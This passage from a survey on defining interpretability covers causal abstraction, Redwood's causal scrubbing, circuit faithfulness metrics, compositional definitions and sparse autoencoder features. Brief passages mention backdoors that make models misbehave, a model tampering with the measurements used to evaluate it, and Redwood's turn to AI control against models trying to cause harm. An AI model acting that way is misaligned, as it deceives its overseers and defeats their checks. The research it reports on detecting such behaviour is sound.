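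### Requiring new inputs or simpler maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the definition in a different way. They accept that, with no limit on the maps, every network implements nearly every algorithm that gives the right answers, and they are willing to keep this as a minimal notion of implementation. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map.

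They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child has learned the general algorithm, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with the arrows, we should conclude that the first test did not show that the child had learned the general algorithm.

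Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that this requirement works. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low, as you would expect if the map had in effect memorised answers for particular names.

However, the result depends heavily on how new the inputs are. The complex maps had passed when tested on new sentences with familiar names, and the parasite features also passed on sentences and sums held back from training. A parasite feature could plausibly pass with new names too, as long as the model still records the subject's gender. The requirement works best against maps that memorise, and researchers still need other tests, such as removing the supposed variable, to catch the rest.

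A third defence is to penalize complex maps. Researchers had already debated this for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so a high score may reveal little about the network. Proposals from 2019 and 2020 included testing whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and measuring how short a description of the probe could be, but none of them settled the debate.

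Alignment maps present the same difficulty. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 85 per cent and a four-layer map has 99 per cent. The four-layer map gives a better explanation if the network stores the variable non-linearly, but a worse one if the extra layers have learned the task. To choose between them, we would need to know how networks store information, which is one of the things researchers hoped to find out by using the method. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case.

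### Whether the exact definition helped

Putnam and Searle had made similar arguments decades before Sutter and colleagues, researchers were debating powerful probes by 2019, and the first DAS experiments included random networks. These earlier warnings did not settle whether a better test would solve the problem. Because the definition was exact, Sutter and colleagues could prove that no number of additional swaps would be enough if the map was unrestricted. The definition's defenders then had to state what else they required.

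This also brought the two sides closer together than the attention dispute did. Geiger and Icard, who helped develop the theory, accepted the theorem within months and agreed that good explanations need a further condition. Both sides now regard generalisation to new inputs as important, although neither has defined exactly how different those inputs must be.

The theorem had less effect on everyday practice, partly because most researchers were already using linear maps. It gave them a better reason to keep doing so, but there is little sign that anyone withdrew an explanation because of it. Parasite features are a more direct challenge to current methods, since they can appear with linear maps and on a variable considered plausible in a standard benchmark. Sutter, Yao and colleagues published that result only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether other researchers will adopt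 their checks.

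## Causal scrubbing and scores for circuits

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, introduced another way to test an explanation by swapping activations. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, complained that researchers designed new experiments for every explanation and relied on their own judgement to interpret the results. It wanted to derive the experiment automatically from the explanation. Causal scrubbing checks whether the network can still do its task after every swap that the explanation permits, whereas causal abstraction compares the network's output after a swap with the output of an algorithm.

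### How causal scrubbing works

1. Draw the network's calculation as a graph, with arrows showing which parts feed into which.
2. Draw the explanation as a smaller graph, label each node with what it supposedly computes, and match it to a part of the network. Parts without a match are irrelevant, according to the explanation.
3. Pick an input and work backwards from the output. Give each matched part its activations from a random input on which its label has the same value. Give the unmatched parts their activations from any random input.
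4. Make all these swaps at once, repeat with many inputs, and measure how well the network performs.

The score is

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The original loss is that of the untouched network, and the scrubbed loss is that of the network after the swaps. The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs at random with the right answers to other inputs.

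This example is adapted from the full write-up, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Suppose a network sees three dice and outputs "yes" if the first or second shows more than 3. Part A checks the first die and part B checks the second. If the explanation matches this exactly and the dice show (5, 6, 1), A's activations can come from any roll whose first die shows more than 3, such as (4, 2, 2), and B's from any roll whose second die does, such as (1, 5, 6). The network still outputs "yes" with activations from different rolls, and its output will be right for every other roll too.

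Suppose someone thinks A checks whether the first die shows more than 2. They will sometimes replace a 5 with a 3, and the network will be wrong on 12.5 per cent of rolls. If they think instead that the second die is irrelevant, they will give B a random roll, and the network will be wrong on 25 per cent. Shuffling the answers makes it wrong on 37.5 per cent. With the error rate as the loss, the correct explanation scores 100 per cent, the one with the wrong threshold scores 67 per cent, and the one without the second die scores 33 per cent.

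Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Chan and colleagues preferred to swap in the part's activations from a random input, which have the usual range and variation but no connection with the right answer. They preferred this because calling a part irrelevant usually means that its activations contain no information the task needs, not that the network would work without the part.

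### Results on brackets and repeated text

Redwood first tested its explanation of a small network that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers thought three attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) carried the results of checking these two conditions to the output. This explanation recovered 93 per cent of the network's performance. The score fell to 88 per cent when they added an explanation of how the network checks the first condition, to 84 per cent when they added one for the second instead, and to 72 per cent when they added both.

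The explanation scored 72 per cent, but the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22. Ignoring the brackets and giving every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced, which is the true proportion, would give a loss of only 0.57. The score was high because the shuffled loss was 4.30. The network's predictions are very confident, so the loss is large when they are paired with the wrong answers. A member of the team later acknowledged that they should have reported the comparison with a constant 26 per cent guess, but still considered the explanation meaningful.

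The second case concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely to come next. In the standard account, a head in the first layer labels each fragment of text with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer finds a fragment whose label matches the current fragment. The induction head's query is what it searches for, the keys are what it compares the query with, and the values are what it copies. In this account, queries and values depend only on the fragments themselves, and keys only on the labels.

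*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this on a language model with two layers of eight heads. The table shows the percentage of the induction heads' contribution that remained when the researchers scrubbed each ingredient separately and then all three together.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
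| Also lets queries and keys use the last three fragments | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead describes three of those heads by a simple rule, for queries only | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The keys and values look fairly well explained in the first row, but the full explanation recovers only 35 per cent of the performance. Researchers who tested one part at a time could easily have missed how incomplete it was. The fourth explanation has the highest score partly because it is less specific about what the first-layer heads do. The researchers went on to the fifth because it is more specific and still recovers most of the performance.

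The researchers who proposed the standard account may not have learned much from this. When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of them and asked what share it would recover, their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently knew that their account left a lot out.

### Wrong explanations with perfect scores

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tried the test on small artificial programs whose correct explanations were known. It often worked well. One program added four digits in a particular order. Among 24 explanations that differed only in the order, those with more of it wrong got worse scores.

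But errors can cancel. Suppose a program should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly thinks that it ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry with one from a random list. In half of cases the entry stays the same, and so does the error of 2. In a quarter of cases 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0, while in another quarter −1 becomes 1 and it rises to 4. The average error is

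½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

which is what it was before, so the false explanation scores 100 per cent. This is more likely when a network does its task poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some of its answers.

Looking at individual inputs would reveal this mistake, and Redwood's researchers had begun doing this. Some readers proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original ones. Redwood's researchers objected that an explanation would then have to account for random noise, even if the noise had nothing to do with why the network performs well. Another proposal was to let an adversary choose the most damaging swaps the explanation permits.

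An explanation can also pass the test because it is too coarse. If it treats a large section of a network as a single node that sorts a list, every swap takes place outside that node, so the test cannot show which sorting method the section uses. An explanation that splits the node into the steps of one method risks a low score if the network uses another, which gives vague explanations an advantage. Chan and colleagues preferred more specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not try to define specificity.

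The bracket experiments had similar problems. Redwood's first guess, that two of the heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, scored 88 per cent. Adding that they also checked whether the string began with an opening bracket raised the score to 93 per cent, but the first score had given no sign that a condition was missing. In another experiment, a more detailed account of one head's inputs raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent, even though it permitted more swaps. The researchers did not believe that the explanation had improved, because swapping inputs independently can break up correlated errors and so improve the network's performance by accident.

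A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically right. A lower score could mean either that the explanation had missed some minor factors or that it was too incomplete to be useful.

### Why Redwood left interpretability

In December 2023 or later, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, assessed the work in a comment on Redwood Research's post. He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains, "by a pretty large margin", but he said its main contribution was negative results. It had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people claimed, and it had given mediocre results for another well-known circuit. These findings led his team to abandon interpretability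 a few months later, and he was glad they did, but as far as he could tell the findings had little influence on anyone else.

Shlegeris suspected three main reasons for this. The test was moderately annoying to implement. It made researchers' explanations look bad, in his view because they were bad, so few people had an incentive to get it working. And the field did not focus much on checking whether explanations were faithful. He added that Redwood had failed to persuade many people that a low score meant an explanation was unfaithful in an important way.

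By then he thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and that nobody would, so measures of faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

A commenter on the review agreed that low scores had discouraged people from adopting the test, but pointed to successful uses on toy models. The commenter had used it to check a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. These successes fit Shlegeris's view, since he had made an exception for toy models.

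Some researchers thought the test was too strict. One of its inventors disagreed, arguing that a failed test is evidence against an explanation because the explanation implies that the swaps should not hurt the model's performance. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that an explanation is complete, but it matters less to someone who wants only a rough account of the most important parts.

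Causal scrubbing was also slow. It traces every path through the explanation's graph separately, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, avoids this by going through a network's connections to find the ones that matter, though it is also slow when there are many connections. One of its authors said that causal scrubbing had inspired it, which is some evidence that causal scrubbing guided its design. But ACDC did not simply follow from the definition, because it looks for a hypothesis rather than testing a given one as causal scrubbing does.

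Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the team's decision in more detail in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026). Around December 2022, during a break in a training course on interpretability, Shlegeris spent part of a week wondering whether the field made sense. The low scores were one reason for doubt. Greenblatt felt that published papers had given an exaggerated impression of how much researchers understood. The team had also made little progress, and for most of the practical uses it considered, an easier method seemed to be available that did not require explanations people could understand.

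Redwood then tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) with methods partly based on causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better. This was one of the reasons it later moved towards AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even against a model trying to cause harm. Shlegeris has since said that interpretability research may be worthwhile for other reasons.

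His doubts about existing explanations were not unusual. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue that included Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, one participant said in an opening statement that current work failed to explain much of models' performance, and took this as a sign that the field was far from useful.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

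*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit on which causal scrubbing gave mediocre results. The paper explains how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out this task. One class, the name movers, copies the right name to the output, while another suppresses the name that appears twice.

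They evaluated the circuit on three criteria. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(X) how well the network does the task when only the parts in X work normally.

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the network, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- Completeness: removing any set of parts K from the circuit has about the same result as removing it from the network, so F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K) for every K in C.
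- Minimality: every part v of the circuit matters in some situation. There must be a set K of other parts such that, once they are gone, removing v as well makes a substantial difference to the circuit's performance.

Suppose a network has three heads. Heads 1 and 2 can each do the whole task, and head 3 does nothing. A circuit containing only head 1 is faithful, because head 1 can do the task alone. But it is not complete, because removing head 1 breaks the circuit but not the network, which still has head 2. A circuit containing heads 1 and 2 is faithful, complete and minimal. It is minimal because each head matters once the other is removed. Adding head 3 would leave the circuit faithful and complete, but no longer minimal.

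The indirect-object circuit has backups of this kind, so researchers using only a faithfulness score could have missed the heads that can take over from others. Completeness is much harder to check because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and researchers can realistically test only some of them. Wang and colleagues found that the three criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

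None of the three criteria tests the description of what each head does. If we labelled a name mover as a head that counts commas, F would not change. Causal scrubbing can test such labels, because a label determines which activations are interchangeable. This makes it a more demanding test, which helps explain how a circuit can do well on its original criteria and only moderately on causal scrubbing.

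### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To calculate F(C), a researcher has to ablate everything outside the circuit, and there are many ways to do this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into whole heads or individual neurons;
- whether to ablate parts, connections between parts or longer paths;
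- whether to replace activations with zero, an average, random noise or values from another input;
- whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some;
- whether to start from a normal run and damage it, or from a damaged run and restore it;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

The paper compares the methods used in earlier studies, including Wang and colleagues', and finds that no two are exactly the same.

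A small example shows how much the replacement value alone can matter. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two heads and answers "yes" if the total is more than 3. Head 1 outputs 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and both answers are equally common. Head 2 outputs 1, 3 or 5 at random. The network is right two-thirds of the time. Someone proposes that head 1 is the whole circuit and ablates head 2 to check.

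| Replacement for head 2's output | Possible totals | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 or −1 | 50% |
| Average (3) | 4 or 2 | 100% |
| Value from a random input | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 67% |

With zeros, the circuit always outputs "no" and looks useless. With the average, it does better than the network it is supposed to explain. With values from random inputs, it matches the network's accuracy exactly. The three methods test different things, because head 2 contains no information about the right answer, but the network still relies on its usual level to reach the threshold. A researcher who reports only that the circuit is "faithful" hasn't said which of these they tested. Benchmarks such as MIB standardize these choices, but researchers still have to decide whether a benchmark's ablation suits their claim.

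The indirect-object task remained a standard test case in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 Small gets only 79.7 per cent of the prompts right. These failures are useful for studying mistakes, but they also let errors cancel in an average score, as in the example of the program whose answers were always too high.

Scores for this task also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used automated methods to find circuits on one version of the task, then tested them on others. With one method, a circuit found on prompts from a different domain had a faithfulness score of 0.42 on the standard two-person prompts, while the circuit found on the two-person prompts themselves scored only 0.07. Testing only the second circuit would not have shown that the method could find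 a better one from different prompts.

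## Compositional definitions

Compositional definitions concern how explanations of a network's parts fit together, whereas causal scrubbing and circuit scores test an explanation as a whole. If one researcher explains a network's colour detector and another explains its shape detector, the two explanations should combine into a correct explanation of whatever uses both detectors.

The idea comes from linguistics. According to compositional semantics, the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. People understand "purple giraffe" the first time they hear it because they know both words and what an adjective does to a noun. Most exact versions of the idea follow the logician Richard Montague's work of 1970:

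meaning(A joined to B) = meaning(A) ∗ meaning(B)

where ∗ is a rule for combining meanings.

The same equation can serve as a condition on a model. A and B are then parts of a network, each with a human-readable meaning, and the meaning of the connected parts has to match the combination of their separate meanings. For example, one part might respond to red things, another to circles, and a third only when both of the others respond. By the equation, the third part should respond only to red circles. If it also responds to buses, at least one of the first two parts is mislabeled, even if each label looked right on its own.

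### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the equation into a score. A score is useful because networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and because they don't come with a dictionary that lists the numbers standing for each basic meaning. To compute the tree reconstruction error, or TRE, a researcher finds the dictionary that fits best and measures the error that remains. For two-word phrases,

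TRE = average over phrases of distance( f(a b), v(a) ∗ v(b) )

where f(a b) is the network's representation of the phrase, and v(a) and v(b) are the dictionary entries for its words. Longer phrases have a tree structure, and the same rule applies at each branch.

A network might represent each phrase as a single number: 3 for "red square", 5 for "red circle", 4 for "blue square" and 6 for "blue circle". If ∗ is addition, a dictionary with red = 1, blue = 2, square = 2 and circle = 4 reproduces all four numbers, so the TRE is 0. If "blue circle" were 10 instead, no dictionary would reproduce all four, and the best ones would leave a total error of 4 across the four phrases, for a TRE of 1.

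Andreas tried this on representations of phrases learned from news text, again using addition. People had rated how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words, giving high ratings to phrases like "graduate student" and low ones to phrases like "gravy train". Phrases with higher ratings tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "nest egg" and "lip service" had some of the highest.

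The researcher has to choose the combining rule in advance, or at least restrict it. Andreas proved that if every input has its own description and ∗ can be any function, some choice of ∗ always gives a TRE of zero, because ∗ can store the right answer for every pair. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem about alignment maps six years later, and the remedy in both cases is to allow only simple functions.

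A network with a low TRE doesn't necessarily perform well. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described objects to a listener in an invented code. Pairs with more compositional codes had a smaller gap between their performance on familiar and new objects, but they also tended to perform worse overall. Some speakers sent the same message for every object, which is perfectly regular but useless. Other pairs did well on new objects with codes that were not very compositional, which counts against earlier claims that networks need compositional codes to handle new objects.

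Other researchers soon adopted TRE. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divided it by the TRE for randomly assigned attributes, because some representations are easier to decompose than others regardless of the attributes. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) used it to compare image models, *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) used it for invented codes, and *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applied it to phrases in language models. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on invented codes, included it. These researchers used TRE to study representations, not to decide whether an explanation of a network was correct.

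### Neurons described by logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used composition to explain single neurons. An earlier method, Network Dissection, had given each neuron the one concept that best matched the places in images where it was active. Mu and Andreas allowed combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They defined the best explanation as the formula with the highest overlap:

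overlap = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) ÷ (pixels where at least one of these holds)

If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true of 150, and 50 pixels are in both groups, the overlap is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A neuron counts as active only on the 0.5 per cent of pixels where its activation is highest. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, and repeats.

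In a network that classifies scenes, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because allowing longer formulas can only improve the best fit. Even with the longer formulas, the formula and the neuron overlap on average on only about a tenth of the pixels that either picks out. But some of the longer formulas corrected earlier labels in informative ways. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron evidently responds to many kinds of sports ground.

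Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. A neuron's formula alone was not enough to tell which group it belonged in. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the formula looks like a random list because the image labels don't include that concept.

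They also found that the scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31), but a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on inputs that activated such neurons (−0.60). Short formulas fitted the second network best where it relied on crude shortcuts, such as reporting a contradiction when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second did not.

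This is a weaker use of composition than in Montague's equation. The formula's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts, but nothing shows that the network computes "water" and "blue" separately and then combines them.

Several later methods build on this one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended it beyond a neuron's highest activations. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, points out a limitation of the original method, which needs images in which someone has marked every object. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gets the markings from another model instead.

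Because "best" was defined exactly, researchers could also check whether the search found the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, within the usual restrictions on the formula's form. When concepts overlapped in the images, 10 to 40 per cent of the explanations from the older search were not the best available.

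### Diagrams with meanings attached

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they connect. In its diagrams, a box is a process and a wire carries something from one box to the next. People can join boxes end to end or place them side by side. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, describe a model in three layers:

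1. The structure is the diagram itself, before anyone has decided what the boxes calculate.
2. The semantics assigns an actual calculation to every box. Joining two boxes has to correspond to running one calculation after the other, which is Montague's condition again. Mathematicians call such an assignment a functor.
3. The interpretation translates wires and boxes into human terms. It might name one wire "brightness" and specify that 0 on that wire means "dark" and 1 means "bright".

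Anyone can draw a neural network as a diagram of boxes and wires, but most of the boxes will have no interpretation. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has an interpretation.

For such a model, the diagram itself can provide explanations. One of their examples is a language model built from the grammar of its input, "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire". Each person has a wire, and each verb is a box that acts on the people involved. No path leads from Claire's wire to Bob's final state, so nothing about Claire can affect the answer to "Is Bob employed?" To check that the model uses the verb as expected, a researcher can replace the "hired" box with "fired" and see if the answer changes.

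Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is not fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term "human-friendly". Two people could agree on a model's diagram but disagree about whether the model is interpretable. They also treat size separately, so an enormous set of readable rules still counts as interpretable, even though it fails Lipton's simulatability requirement because nobody could work through it by hand. They leave open how to train a model on raw data so that its parts are meaningful, a goal they call a "holy grail".

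### The user's model and the real one

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from the user's ability to predict a model, as simulatability does, but replace experiments on people with an equation:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Here m is the model, h is the user's mental model and τ translates the model's variables into the user's terms. In their example, the model's input is a zero or a one, either red or not, and it outputs 1 if the digit is even. Given a zero that isn't red, it outputs 1, which translates as "even". Translating the input instead gives "not a one, not red", from which the user also concludes "even". The model is interpretable to that user if the two routes agree for every input, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some.

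*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first of four conditions. It calls them symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

- **Inference equivariance:** the user's mental model and the real model agree after translation.
- **Information invariance:** a smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters to the output. The brightness of one pixel, for example, does not matter when telling cats from dogs.
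- **Concept-closure invariance:** translating a concept does not change which objects it covers. "Black" can become "noir" but not "un".
- **Structural invariance:** the model has a form the user can reason about. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot follow a model that says yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a researcher with a wider range of mental models can.

The second condition addresses a practical problem. Checking the first condition directly requires a table with a row for every possible input, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the size of the input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Both papers wrongly state that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Still, at a billion images a second, the check would take about 40 trillion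 years.

Barbiero and colleagues propose checking concepts instead of pixels. If 20 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red" and "round", contain everything that matters to the output, the table needs only 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Their 2025 paper presents a theorem that this check takes fewer steps than checking the full pixel table if and only if such a compression exists and the translation preserves the concepts.

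This makes the step from concepts to output much easier to check, but not the step from pixels to concepts. Someone still has to check that the network recognises "red" correctly in every possible image, and there are as many images as before. In practice, researchers train the network to match human labels on a sample. A table is also unnecessary if the user knows the model's form. Two weighted sums of 100 pixels agree on every image if their 100 weights and one constant are the same, so 101 comparisons are enough.

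The conditions may also be too loose. An accurate classifier of dogs could use "dog" as its only concept and then output that concept unchanged. This preserves all the relevant information, uses a word people understand and has the simplest possible form. But it doesn't show how the network recognises dogs. The 2026 paper excludes models whose output depends on only one input, and it would need a similar rule for concepts to exclude this case.

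### Whether feature attribution fails the conditions

The 2026 paper lists feature attribution among its "disqualified approaches". Attribution methods score the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller set of variables, so the paper concludes that they leave the check intractable.

This is too strong as a general claim. A loan model with two yes-or-no inputs can be written as a table of four rows, so it needs no compression. LIME and SHAP can also score regions of an image instead of pixels, which reduces the number of variables. Some attributions also help people predict a model, which is the purpose of the first condition, as Grad-CAM heatmaps did for Colin and colleagues' classifier of huskies and wolves.

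A better reason to doubt that attribution scores can meet the first condition is that they leave out how the inputs combine. The model that approves a loan only if the applicant has both an income and a clean record can get the same scores as one that outputs the average of the two inputs. For an applicant who has both, and a baseline applicant who has neither, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each input a score of ½ under either model. But for an applicant with only an income, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs ½. A user who sees only the scores cannot know which output to expect, so feature attribution fails even when the table is tiny.

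### Joining causal and compositional abstraction

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several definitions of causal abstraction, including those based on interchange interventions and on distributed variables, are cases of one equation:

τ(answer to a question about the network) = answer to the matching question about the algorithm, given τ(input)

A "question" can be an ordinary prediction or the result of an intervention. This has the same form as Barbiero and colleagues' equation, and they acknowledge that causal abstraction inspired theirs.

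Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, which requires the individual steps to match as well as the answers. For the algorithm that computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c, some part of the network must take the activations that represent a and b and produce those that represent S. This partly addresses Muratore and Mathis's point that interchange intervention accuracy ignores an algorithm's steps. Lorenz and Tull leave to future work how often real cases satisfy the stricter relation and how much it matters.

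### Who has used the definitions

Mu and Andreas's definition has had the clearest influence on methods. They built their search to maximise the overlap score, and other researchers then extended the search, replaced its data and corrected its results. They took the score from Network Dissection, so the logical formulas were the new part of their definition.

The category-theoretic definitions mostly describe models that already existed. Linear models, rule lists and causal models came long before Tull and colleagues' definition. Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts and then use them to predict the answer, date from 2020, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that these models already enforce concept closure by construction. Their 2025 blueprint for interpretable models draws on earlier designs, including several that members of the team helped develop between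 2022 and 2024. PyC, a software library released since then for building concept-based models, does use the definition, but its developers are the definition's inventors and their collaborators.

These definitions have exposed some bad explanations, such as the "bullring" label and the formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin improved on. In both cases, researchers kept the general approach and switched to a label or formula that fitted better. The 2026 conditions would have much larger consequences, since they also rule out sparse autoencoders and any concept-based model whose last step is an arbitrary neural network. So far this is the inventors' own judgment, supported by definitions and small examples, and there is no sign that anyone has abandoned a method because of it.

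The definitions have not settled whether interpretability can have a universal definition. Barbiero and colleagues offer their conditions as a reply to Kevin Murphy, who wrote in a 2023 textbook that interpretability will never have one. But the conditions allow users' concepts and ways of reasoning to vary, so the same model can be interpretable to a researcher and not to a student.

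## Features and sparse autoencoders: research without an agreed definition

Compositional definitions assume that a researcher already knows which parts of a network to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find those parts, which researchers call features. These features are inside the network, whereas a feature in feature attribution is a piece of the input, such as a word or a person's income. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of the internal kind, but by the end of 2024 they had trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

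Researchers began looking for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to store five features using only two numbers. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The features then interfered with each other slightly, but this rarely mattered because few were active at once. They called this way of storing features superposition. If large networks do the same, their features will not correspond to single neurons.

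### How an SAE learns

An SAE is a small network that takes another network's activations, x, and tries to reproduce them:

z = f(Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The list z has one number for each SAE feature, and f sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active features. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

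The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength λ, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. Some versions instead limit the number of active features directly. The list z is much longer than x. A typical SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights has 73,728 features for 2,304 activations.

Neither term in the SAE's training loss defines a feature. Suppose a network stores colour and shape separately, using four perpendicular directions of length 1 for red, blue, square and circle. Its activations for a red square are the sum of the red and square directions. An SAE that learned these four directions would use two features for a red square, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Another SAE might instead learn a direction of length 1 for each combination, such as "red square". It would use one feature with a value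 of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both SAEs reproduce the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

The loss also doesn't measure whether the network uses a feature, because it compares x̂ only with x. If later layers didn't use some of the activations, the SAE would still be trained to reproduce them and could devote features to them.

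### Competing definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered the first three of these definitions, and other researchers have since used the rest:

- Any function of the input. This is exact but too broad, because it includes arbitrary mixtures, such as "cat plus car".
- A property of the input that people can understand. This would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered before any scientist did.
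- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues had this definition in mind, though they called it slightly circular. Nobody can check it on the network at hand, since it concerns a larger one.
- A neuron, a direction in the activations or a part of a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists all of these as current uses of the word and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.
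- A unit of the SAE itself, as in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). On this definition an SAE cannot fail to find features.
- A geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. This comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

The last definition is the easiest to test, but it depends on an informal notion of a concept, and Barez and colleagues accept that several structures may correspond to the same concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that "feature" can mean either the thing in the network that carries information or the information itself. Learning theorists have an exact definition of feature learning, based on how the neural tangent kernel changes during training. But *Alternating Gradient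 Flows* (2025) notes that this definition offers limited interpretability, while the definitions used in mechanistic interpretability generally lack mathematical precision.

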